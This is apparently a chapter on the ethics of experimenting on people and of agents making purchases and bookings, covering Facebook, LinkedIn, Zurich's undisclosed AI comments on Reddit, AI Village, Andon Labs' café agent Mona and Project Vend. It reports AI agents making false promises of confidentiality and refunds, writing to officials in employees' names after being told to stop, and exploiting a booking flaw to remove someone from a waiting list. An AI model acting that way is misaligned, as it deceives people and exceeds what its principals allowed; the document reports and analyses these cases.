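Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main objections to Facebook's experiment: users had agreed only to the site's standard terms, and nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The study's paper argued that agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy counted as informed consent, but the company added the word "research" to that policy only four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.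 In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules on research, but was concerned that it may not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out. Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

LinkedIn's tests could affect people's livelihoods. Between 2015 and 2019, the company varied the algorithm that suggests new contacts. Some versions suggested more close acquaintances and others more distant ones. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results for more than 20 million people, who formed two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Moderately weak connections led to more job moves than strong ones.

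Critics objected that some members had better access to jobs than others, and that none of them knew. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy. The company ran the tests to improve its suggestions, and the researchers analysed them afterwards, so there is no sign that anyone deliberately gave members a version known to be worse.

How much that matters depends on what LinkedIn would have done without the experiment. If one version had raised a member's chance of getting a new job by 0.1 percentage points, and half of the 20 million members had been shown the other, about 10,000 people would have missed out on a job. If LinkedIn had instead guessed and given everyone the worse version, about 20,000 would have. This defence of experimenting weakens once the results are in, because the company then has little excuse for continuing to show people the worse version.

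### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there to measure how persuasive language models could be. They did not tell the users or the moderators. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. In some cases, the researchers gave the model guesses about a user's age, ethnicity and politics, which another model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. They measured success in "deltas", the marks that users award to comments that change their view. In their draft results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

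Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that they had read every comment before posting it, that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They apologized for breaking the rule. A person therefore approved each message, as Willison wanted the Village's staff to do, but this didn't prevent the deception because the reviewers were looking for harmful content and had accepted the deception as part of the design.

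The deception also damaged the result. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison points to a prompt that let the model invent a persona and past experiences. The study may therefore have found only that debaters who can make up a life story are more persuasive than those who mostly stick to their own. A model that argued honestly would have given a fairer comparison.

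The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, according to Ho (2025). The moderators also complained, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the researchers had later changed their method without going back to the committee. The university at first defended the project as having important insights and minimal risks. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports. The researchers decided not to publish the study, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but hundreds of people had already argued in good faith with its invented characters.

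The moderators were the obvious people for the researchers to ask. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and they have a list of studies they have helped with. They might well have refused this one, but expecting a refusal is a reason to redesign a study rather than keep quiet about it.

### A study run by agents

In 2025 the agents of AI Village were asked to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They decided to test how far humans trust AI recommendations. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes a first plan with 90 conditions and 126 participants, in rooms and time slots that didn't exist.

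The staff intervened because they worried that the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents had. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a machine-written summary, the survey the agents built did promise confidentiality. Everything in the Village is public, so a staff member told the agents to remove the promise and warn people that anyone could read their answers. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey that promised payment and cited an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone.

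The agents recruited 39 people. When they exported the data, they discovered that they had never assigned anyone to a condition. Participants had given the last digit of their birth year, which was meant to determine their condition, but everyone then answered the same questions.

Newer models would probably remember the experimental condition, so the false promises are the more worrying failure. Consent forms normally mention confidentiality and an ethics board, and an agent that has learned this pattern may include both without checking whether either claim is true. The firm's agent could do the same with a line like "We never share your data". As with the emails, every such claim should come from the firm's records.

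A study that can't answer its question wastes its participants' time, even if it treats them politely. A trial run with ten made-up participants would have revealed the Village's mistake before any real people took part.

### Consent, review and the A/B illusion

One ethical position is that experimenters need consent from the people they experiment on and approval from someone with no stake in the result. People are the best judges of what risks they will accept, and experimenters are poor judges of their own projects. The Zurich researchers, for example, presumably meant well but judged their own project poorly.

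In the US, a review board can waive the consent requirement if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Controversy simmers over Facebook's 'emotional contagion' study*, a board applying those rules to Facebook's test would have considered such a waiver. The test might well have gone ahead, but only after an outsider had asked who could be hurt. Researchers can also tell people about a study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. *Bartleby* (Zong and Matias, 2022) discusses this practice for online research.

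Review boards sometimes focus on data privacy and overlook the other ways an experiment can affect people. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries through Meta's A/B testing service. A university board approved the test without requiring consent because the researchers saw only aggregate data. That protects privacy, but it does not affect whether an advertisement could mislead or upset someone.

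The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in a 2015 article, summarized by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), that testing A against B without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing A on everyone based on intuition. She calls the tendency to see risk only in the experiment the *A/B illusion*. If a company may give either version to all its users without asking, each user in a test gets something the company was allowed to give them anyway, and the company learns which version is better.

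Her example is the publisher Pearson, which showed students one of two kinds of encouraging message, or none, as they worked through problems. The test caused an outcry, although nobody had complained about the earlier software, which gave no encouragement. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, it would probably have made the software worse and heard no objections.

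*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read that a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions had listed them on doctors' badges, listed them on posters, or run an experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means "very appropriate", the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted similarly.

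In the four studies where the researchers coded comments, about 18% of the people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

Further studies covered seven other topics. The last column below adds the objection rates for the two policies. The sum is the share of people who would object to a test if everyone who objected to either policy also objected to the test, and no one objected to both policies.

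| Subject | Object to A | Object to B | Object to the test | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
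| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

The test is the least popular option in every row, but objections to it exceed the sum in only one, and barely. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain why the sum matters. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each a problem for 30%, but an experiment that assigns the desserts at random is a problem for 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. In these seven scenarios, they estimated that the tests scored 3.48 on average and each person's less-liked policy 3.44. They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the director who runs the experiment visibly withholds a measure that might save lives.

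Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical criticism by asking the same people about both policies and the test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the test scored below even the policy each person liked less. About 24% of the 1,955 participants objected to the test but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the test best of the three.

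Later replications have not settled whether the finding holds. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports seven replications with 5,200 people and concludes that there is insufficient evidence for a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the one direct replication succeeded, while the other six changed so many details at once that their failure is hard to interpret. Most likely, a minority of people do dislike experiments as such, and the size of that minority varies greatly with the wording.

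Meyer's ethical argument requires each version to be acceptable for everyone and doesn't depend on these surveys. That requirement is a useful test, and the Pearson experiment passes it. The Facebook experiment arguably does too, since Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed and nobody knew whether friends' good news made people happier or more envious. The Zurich study fails because no forum would accept a policy of answering everyone with comments from invented rape victims.

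The firm's price test falls in between. Customers might accept any of the five prices if everyone paid it, but the test creates a separate grievance because two people pay different amounts for the same thing on the same day, and Meyer's argument does not address it.

### People outside the test

Asking everyone in a test for consent still wouldn't protect the people around them. In 2017 a panel convened by American health agencies considered whether researchers should deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. The volunteers could accept the risk for themselves, but not for a sexual partner or an unborn child, and the panel advised against such trials for the time being. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) discusses the general problem. Research rules mostly focus on a study's participants and give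 much weaker protection to *bystanders*, people whom the study affects but doesn't enroll.

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads also face the question of consent. In *Experiments and Consent*, jefftk (2019) quotes the objection that these companies ignore informed consent, and replies that most fields don't require consent for experiments. That is an accurate description of custom, but a pedestrian can't opt out of the street the way a visitor can close a website. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) also raises the issue of regulatory arbitrage, the practice of choosing a test site because its rules are weak.

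Online tests harm bystanders in smaller ways. After the Zurich study, Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert told her followers that members of r/ChangeMyView might no longer trust that they were talking to people. That doubt could affect any reader of the forum, including those who never received an AI comment.

*Interference* is the effect of one test group on the results or welfare of people outside it. On social networks, it spreads between friends. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain made people's Facebook posts gloomier, which in turn affected posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it affected one or two others indirectly. If the effects of Facebook's experiment spread in the same way, they reached many people outside the 689,003 users in it.

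Interference also makes the results wrong. Suppose two similar sellers on a marketplace share 100 buyers equally. The marketplace lets one offer a discount, and that seller now makes 70 sales while the other makes 30. The discount appears to bring 40 extra sales. But if both sellers offered it and no new buyers came, each would make 50 sales again. The true effect on total sales is zero, and the seller without the discount lost 20 sales during the test. Holtz and colleagues compared ways of testing fees on Airbnb and estimated that interference caused about a fifth of the apparent effect in the ordinary test.

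Experimenters have two main remedies:

- *Cluster assignment* gives everyone in a connected group the same version, such as all the sellers in one town. Fewer people then have a neighbour in the other group. The price is precision, because people in a cluster resemble each other. With clusters of 50 people and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about 2, so 10,000 people are worth about 5,000.
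- *Time-based assignment*, also called a switchback, gives everyone the same version for a few hours or days and then switches. This suits delivery and taxi services, where all customers compete for the same drivers. Its weakness is carryover. A customer who saw £24 on Monday may refuse to pay £30 on Tuesday, so experimenters often ignore the results just after each switch.

Both were designed to make the measurement accurate. They may also contain the harm, but a test in one town can still make that town's other sellers lose money, even if the estimate is more accurate.

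### When one group pays for what another learns

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that the presence of a large group of users can make a test worse for a small group. In the paper's example, an app recommends routes over two bridges when it isn't known which is faster. Of every 10,000 users, 9,500 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach either.

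The app uses a standard algorithm that favours whichever option it has the least data on. When everyone uses the app, it has 9,500 reports on the top bridge and at least 475 on the bottom one, so it tends to send the 25 over the bottom bridge to collect more data. If the minority were the only users, it would have at most 25 reports on the top bridge and would send the 25 that way. When the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence slows the minority down overall. The minority's total loss grows with the square root of the number of users, whereas without the majority it would stay below a fixed limit.

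If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get the better outcome in both cases, because the bridges differ too little for any algorithm to identify in time which case it is in.

One way to reduce the harm to the minority is to use a *greedy* algorithm, which always picks what currently looks best and never experiments on purpose. In the worst case, it can settle on a bad choice forever. But if users' circumstances vary enough, their ordinary choices provide the variety that experiments would have, and the harm almost disappears. Somebody has to check whether real users vary enough for this to work.

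Suppose a firm tests two couriers, and most of its customers can use only one of them, while a few villages can use both. The villagers would get most of the experimental deliveries. Their late parcels would barely change the average over all customers, so the firm should look at the results for each group separately.

### Learning from old logs

Records of past behaviour can answer some questions without exposing anyone to anything new. OpenAI, for example, has also used r/ChangeMyView to measure persuasion, but on a downloaded copy. Its models wrote replies to old posts, and testers rated them against the human replies. A tester's rating is weaker evidence than a real change of mind, but no forum member argued with a machine. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, studied the spread of emotions by observing Twitter users instead of manipulating what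 they saw.

If the old records come from a system that made random choices, the firm can estimate how a new rule would have done. This is *off-policy evaluation*. Its simplest formula, *inverse-propensity weighting*, estimates the average result of a new rule *π* as

V(*π*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*π*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *μ*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] · *r*ᵢ.

Here *n* is the number of past visitors, *x*ᵢ is what the firm knew about visitor *i*, *a*ᵢ is the price that visitor saw, and *r*ᵢ is what they spent. The old rule showed that price with probability *μ*, and the new rule would show it with probability *π*. Each visitor counts for more if the old rule seldom showed the price that the new rule would show, to make up for how few visitors saw it.

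Suppose the firm once sold an older product at two prices, which it assigned at random:

| Price | Probability under the old rule | Visitors | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24 | 0.8 | 800 | 16 | £384 |
| £30 | 0.2 | 200 | 3 | £90 |

For the rule "always charge £30", each visitor who saw £30 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else gets 0. The estimate is 5 × £90 / 1,000, or £0.45 per visitor. For "always charge £24", it is 1.25 × £384 / 1,000, or £0.48. The formula also works for a rule the firm never used, such as showing each price half the time, which comes to about £0.47.

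The weakness is that a few visitors can decide the answer. One more sale at £30 would raise the first estimate from £0.45 to £0.60 and reverse the ranking. If the old rule had shown £30 to only 1% of visitors, each of those visitors would have a weight of 100, and a single sale would add £3 per visitor to the estimate. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combines the weights with a model that predicts each result, so that the estimate is sound if either the model or the probabilities are right.

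Weighting cannot estimate the results of a price that nobody saw, because *μ* is then zero. The formula also fails if a person chose the prices for reasons missing from the log. If the owner charged £30 only before Christmas, sales due to the season would look like an effect of the price. The firm should therefore record the probability of every random choice its agent makes. Keeping this record takes almost no effort, and it may spare a later group of visitors from being tested.

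### The law on testing with people

The main American rules for research on people, known as the *Common Rule*, require review by a board and, unless the board waives it, informed consent. They apply to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities extend them to all their research. They usually do not cover a company that tests its own website with its own money, however large the test. This is why Facebook did not have to submit its experiment for review, and why Cornell could decide that it did not have to review the experiment either. Maryland is an exception, since a state law extends the federal rules to all research on people there.

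Companies still have to obey ordinary law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company takes a risk if it lies to customers in a test, even if no research rule covers the test. But enforcement comes only after the test has happened, and only if someone finds out.

The EU's AI Act sets conditions in advance, though only for some uses. It lists "high-risk" areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A developer who wants to test a system from this list in the real world before putting it on the market, outside a supervised scheme that the Act calls a sandbox, must meet these conditions among others:

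- A national authority approves the plan, and the developer registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their personal data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

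Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept consent and reversibility as conditions for testing. The European Commission's proposal for those amendments also allowed testing under these conditions for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

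Reversibility is the most useful condition to borrow. If a test system rejects an applicant, the employer can reconsider them as long as the job is still open. Once someone else has started work, the employer can overrule the system's decision but cannot undo its effect.

The price of an ordinary product isn't on the list, so the firm's test needs no approval under the Act. Rules on personalized pricing may apply if the agent uses personal data to decide who sees which price, but not if it assigns prices purely at random. EU consumer law requires sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalized a price, and New York has required a similar notice since November 2025.

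### Five prices and 10,000 visitors

Price tests have gone wrong for larger firms. In 2000, Amazon charged customers different prices for the same DVDs, and the customers found out by comparing what they had been charged. Amazon said that the prices were random, refunded an average of $3.10 to 6,896 people, and promised that in any future test every buyer would end up paying the lowest price. In December 2025, the grocery service Instacart ended its price tests after Consumer Reports and another group showed that shoppers were getting different prices for the same items from the same shop.

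The firm plans to charge £24. Its agent proposes testing £18, £20, £22, £24 and £30 on 2,000 visitors each. Based on the old logs, £30 seems to earn about as much as £24, but those logs are for a different product and include only three sales at £30, so they can't replace a test.

They can show that this one is badly designed. If 2% of visitors buy at £24 and 1.5% at £30, the firm should expect 40 sales and 30, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of evidence, the firm would need about 11,000 visitors for each price, more than it has for all five combined. With two prices and 5,000 visitors each, it could reliably detect a fall from 2% to about 1.3%. It should test two prices that are far apart, or accept that testing five will reveal only large differences. Otherwise it will repeat the Village's mistake, though less obviously,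 by taking up people's time with a study that can't answer its question.

If the firm keeps the £30 price in the test, it should later refund buyers the difference between that and the usual £24. The refunds would cost the £180 already in the ledger, which is small beside the £4,800 for components. The firm shouldn't announce the refund before people buy, because they would then respond to a price of £24. But it can say on the page that it is testing prices and that nobody will end up paying more than the usual price. This notice may make some visitors wait or ask for the lowest price, which would make the results less accurate. If the firm can't accept that, it can drop £30 and test only discounts.

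If the agent showed everyone the same price on any given day, two friends shopping on the same afternoon wouldn't see different prices. Shops already change their prices from day to day, and few customers think it unfair. With 500 visitors a day, the test would last 20 days, with four days for each of the five prices. The agent should choose the order at random, so that £18 doesn't always fall on a weekend. Four days per price is very few if sales vary a lot from day to day, which is another reason to test two prices instead of five.

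The firm's other branches can also interfere with the email test. Some of the 200 shopkeepers will look at the website after reading the enquiry email. A shopkeeper who has just read that the product sells for £24 and finds it there for £18 will conclude that the firm means to undercut its own retailers. The shop may then decline for a reason unrelated to the product, in which case the price test has distorted the results of the email test and lost the firm some goodwill. The simplest solution is to finish one test before starting the other.

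When the agent makes test purchases on a copy of the site, it should also check that every record contains the price, the probability of showing it and the result. It can then start with a small group of customers and enlarge the group. Before it starts, someone who won't benefit from the sales, such as an accountant or another shop owner, should read the plan. The firm has no ethics board and doesn't need one for a £6 price difference, but an outsider may ask why anyone should pay £30.

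## Making purchases, bookings and other commitments

A price on the firm's website doesn't commit it to anything until somebody buys, but an order for components commits it as soon as the seller accepts. The firm then owes £400, and the seller has put aside a part that another customer might have wanted. A seller can delete an unwanted email but has to pack an order it has accepted. If the firm changes its mind, someone must pay for the packing, the delivery and perhaps a lost sale. Free bookings can also lose a business sales, because a restaurant that keeps a table for the firm may turn other diners away.

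### An agent that ran a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona manages almost everything else. According to *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026), Andon Labs briefly instructed Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

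It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, also lists 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Andon Labs paid for the surplus stock, but other people had to help correct the mistakes. Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. A supplier who receives three such emails must read them all to work out which one is current. A single message with the order number would have been enough. Mona's first application for outdoor seating included a sketch it had made without ever seeing the street, though a barista could have gone outside to check it. The police sent the application back for revision.

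PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds, from the same account, that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and compensated with emergency grocery deliveries. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. Mona also wrote to alcohol licensing officials in an Andon Labs employee's name and, after being told to stop, did so again in another employee's name.

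Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the ordering errors on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the agent may place it again. This explains the repeated orders better than it explains the eggs, because ordering them was a mistake even the first time.

Mona also made commitments as a seller. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes redeemable for coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. By June, Andon Labs had replaced the Gemini model behind Mona with GPT 5.5, but the café would still owe a coffee for every unused code. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

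Only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained at that point, though Brooks had reported in May that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

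One café is too few to show how often agents make such mistakes, especially since Andon Labs set out to find failures and nobody has published a count of the orders that went smoothly. The case is better evidence about who is burdened by correcting them, since most of the surplus stayed on the café's own shelf, while suppliers and police officers had to deal with the emails and the sketch.

### What changed in Project Vend

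Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried a smaller shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that they named Claudius. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the part of the first instructions that limited orders, which told Claudius it had room for about 30 of each product and should not order far more. The shop lost money anyway, partly because Claudius sold goods below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

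Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more controls. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could collect a customer's money before ordering, so an invented or abandoned request no longer left the shop with unwanted stock. Anthropic also made it use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose and quoted delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

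Anthropic considers the forced procedures among the most effective changes. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect from that of the better models or of employees growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Still, the most useful controls ensured that the agent had a relevant fact, or that the shop had been paid, before the agent made a promise.

Supervision by a second agent worked less well. Anthropic appointed an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which meant giving up all the revenue. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion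 futures. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, so it had many of the same blind spots.

Claudius could not pay for anything itself in either phase, so a person saw every purchase first. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, has more freedom. In *On Running a Real Business*, it describes approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking a human, but immediately reporting a broken checkout tool. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible, because the broken tool blocked Luna's work, while it could commit the shop's money without help.

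### What simultaneous buyers would add

These agents mostly acted in sequence. Even Mona's ten orders in 48 hours were about five hours apart on average, so a record of the first could have existed before the second was placed. Parallel branches make the same error even with perfect memory, because the other orders don't exist yet when each branch checks.

Suppose a café wants to keep 600 napkins in stock and has 100 left. Four branches notice the shortage at the same moment and each orders 500, so 2,000 arrive. Shops avoid this by counting what is already on its way:

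order size = target stock − (stock on hand + stock on order).

After the first branch orders 500, the formula gives an order of zero for the other three, as long as each branch records its order before the next one checks, as with the shared email allowance.

Simultaneous orders can also mislead sellers, as Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described in a 1997 article on supply chains. When buyers feared a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s, they placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever could deliver first and cancelled the rest. Manufacturers mistook the duplicates for a surge in demand. If the firm's 12 branches each order the same part from a different seller, every seller sees a new customer, so some may buy more stock.

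### Speculative booking

*Speculative booking* means holding several tables, rooms or appointments while intending to keep only one. Agents have reason to do this because cancelling is often free and an extra booking takes no effort. Suppose 100 people each want one of a town's 100 restaurant tables, and each person's agent books four. The first 25 people take all the tables, and the other 75 find the town fully booked. Most of them will get a table if the first 25 cancel their extra bookings promptly, but some will have changed their plans by then. If the agents cancel only an hour before dinner, the restaurants will have empty tables and the other 75 people will eat at home.

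Much of the evidence about unused bookings predates AI agents. In 2014 the ride service Lyft accused employees of its rival Uber of ordering and cancelling more than 5,000 rides, which Uber denied. In late 2024 New York passed a law against selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement, after complaints that resellers used bots to book tables and left the unsold ones empty. Both disputes were about deliberate exploitation, but an agent with an innocent task could also leave bookings unused if it held several while deciding which to keep.

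An agent can also displace other people with a single booking. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant for a place in a popular morning gym class. According to the excerpt quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the assistant used a flaw in the booking software to reserve a class months earlier than the gym allowed. Then, without being asked, it removed someone ahead of Andrew on a waiting list.

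The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a notice pointing out that the agent could not reverse the removal. It recommended that people review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users of a service (ASD, 2026). The case shows why an agent should treat a place in a queue as belonging to the person who holds it, even when the software allows a change, though this was not speculative booking, since Andrew wanted the class.

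### Ordering without surplus commitments

The agent should begin by asking for quotations. A seller who answers with a price and a delivery date has spent a few minutes but hasn't reserved any stock. If the agent only needs to know whether a part is available for under £450, it may be able to find out from the quotations without placing any trial orders. Published prices are better, because the agent can read them without taking up a seller's time.

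When the agent must reserve something while it compares offers, it should ask for a hold that expires automatically. For flights booked at least a week ahead, US rules require airlines either to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. If the agent crashes during an unpaid hold, the hold lapses and another passenger can buy the seat. But if it has paid for a ticket and crashes before cancelling, the firm using the agent is left with a ticket it doesn't want, and the seat stays empty.

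Short holds also make parts unavailable to other customers for less time. Holding twelve parts for 24 hours takes up 288 part-hours, while holding them for 30 minutes takes up six. The agent should gather its quotations first and hold only the two or three best offers. It shouldn't keep renewing a hold, because that would defeat the purpose of the time limit.

A single process should control the budget and the list of orders. Branches propose purchases, and this process approves them one at a time and combines them where it can. Sending one order to the disposables supplier instead of ten would have saved Mona's café most of its $106. But the process needs a record of each supplier's deadline, or it will wait for further requests and miss the delivery.

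Like the emails, each order needs an idempotency key, such as "hinge, trial order, seller 4". The key lets a seller recognise and ignore a retry, but it doesn't show whether another branch has ordered the same hinge elsewhere. The firm's own list therefore needs a second key, "hinge, trial order", that covers all sellers and has a limit on quantity. The firm must also keep its list for longer than payment services keep their keys, because some discard a key after about a day and would treat a later retry as a new order.

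Once the agent has chosen, it should cancel the other orders immediately, before the sellers pack anything. It should send one message per cancellation, giving the order number and the change, and keep the order on its list until the seller confirms. An agent's statement that it has cancelled or refunded something does not prove that it has. Brooks reports that in an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending business, the agent promised customers refunds that it never paid.

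### What 12 trial orders cost

Suppose the firm orders one £400 component from each of 12 sellers, inspects them, keeps three and returns nine. For each return, the firm pays £12 in postage and a £40 restocking fee. The seller loses £8 on the original delivery, £5 on 20 minutes of work, and £60 because it must sell the opened component at a discount. The restocking fee reduces the seller's loss from £73 to £33.

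Nine returns then cost the firm 9 × £52 = £468 and the sellers 9 × £33 = £297. At a return rate of *r*, the firm pays £624*r* and the sellers £396*r*. The table compares this with three alternatives, leaving out the price of the parts the firm keeps.

| Plan | Cost to the firm | Cost to the sellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 12, return nine on these terms | £468 | £297 | £765 |
| Order 12, return nine to sellers that offer free returns | £0 | £765 | £765 |
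| Order 12, cancel nine before dispatch without a fee | £0 | £22.50 | £22.50 |
| Get 12 quotations, order four, return one | £52 | £48 | £100 |

The third row is based on ten minutes of a seller's time for each cancelled order, and the fourth on five minutes for each quotation. Cancelling before dispatch is cheapest, but the firm never sees the nine components, so it works better for choosing between delivery dates than between materials. Quotations remove most of the waste and still let the firm inspect four parts.

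Free returns shift the cost to the sellers without reducing the total, so an agent that counts only the firm's spending has no reason to order fewer than 12. The firm's shared ledger should therefore record the £765 whether or not returns are free.

When the parts are custom-made, the firm bears the loss instead of the sellers. If the sellers cut metal to the firm's own design and accept no returns, the firm pays £3,600 for nine parts it doesn't want. The sellers are paid in full, but their metal and labour have gone into parts that nobody will use.

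### Whom a mistaken order binds

If the agent orders 120 components instead of 12, the firm will usually have to rely on the seller's goodwill to undo the order. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because software took part in forming it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms.

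The Uniform Act also lets a person undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule helps a customer who types 120 instead of 12 into a firm's ordering system, but by its wording it doesn't help a firm whose own software makes the mistake.

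Such a firm can still turn to the ordinary law of mistake, under which a court may release a buyer if the seller knew or should have known that the order was wrong. A wholesaler might well suspect a mistake if a small café ordered six million napkins, but 6,000 is a normal quantity.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar question in 2020, in a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trader B2C2. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's software sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court decided that Quoine had no right to reverse them. It judged whether B2C2 knew of a mistake by looking at what the programmer had known when writing the software. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be harder to apply to a language model because no programmer decides in advance what the model will offer.

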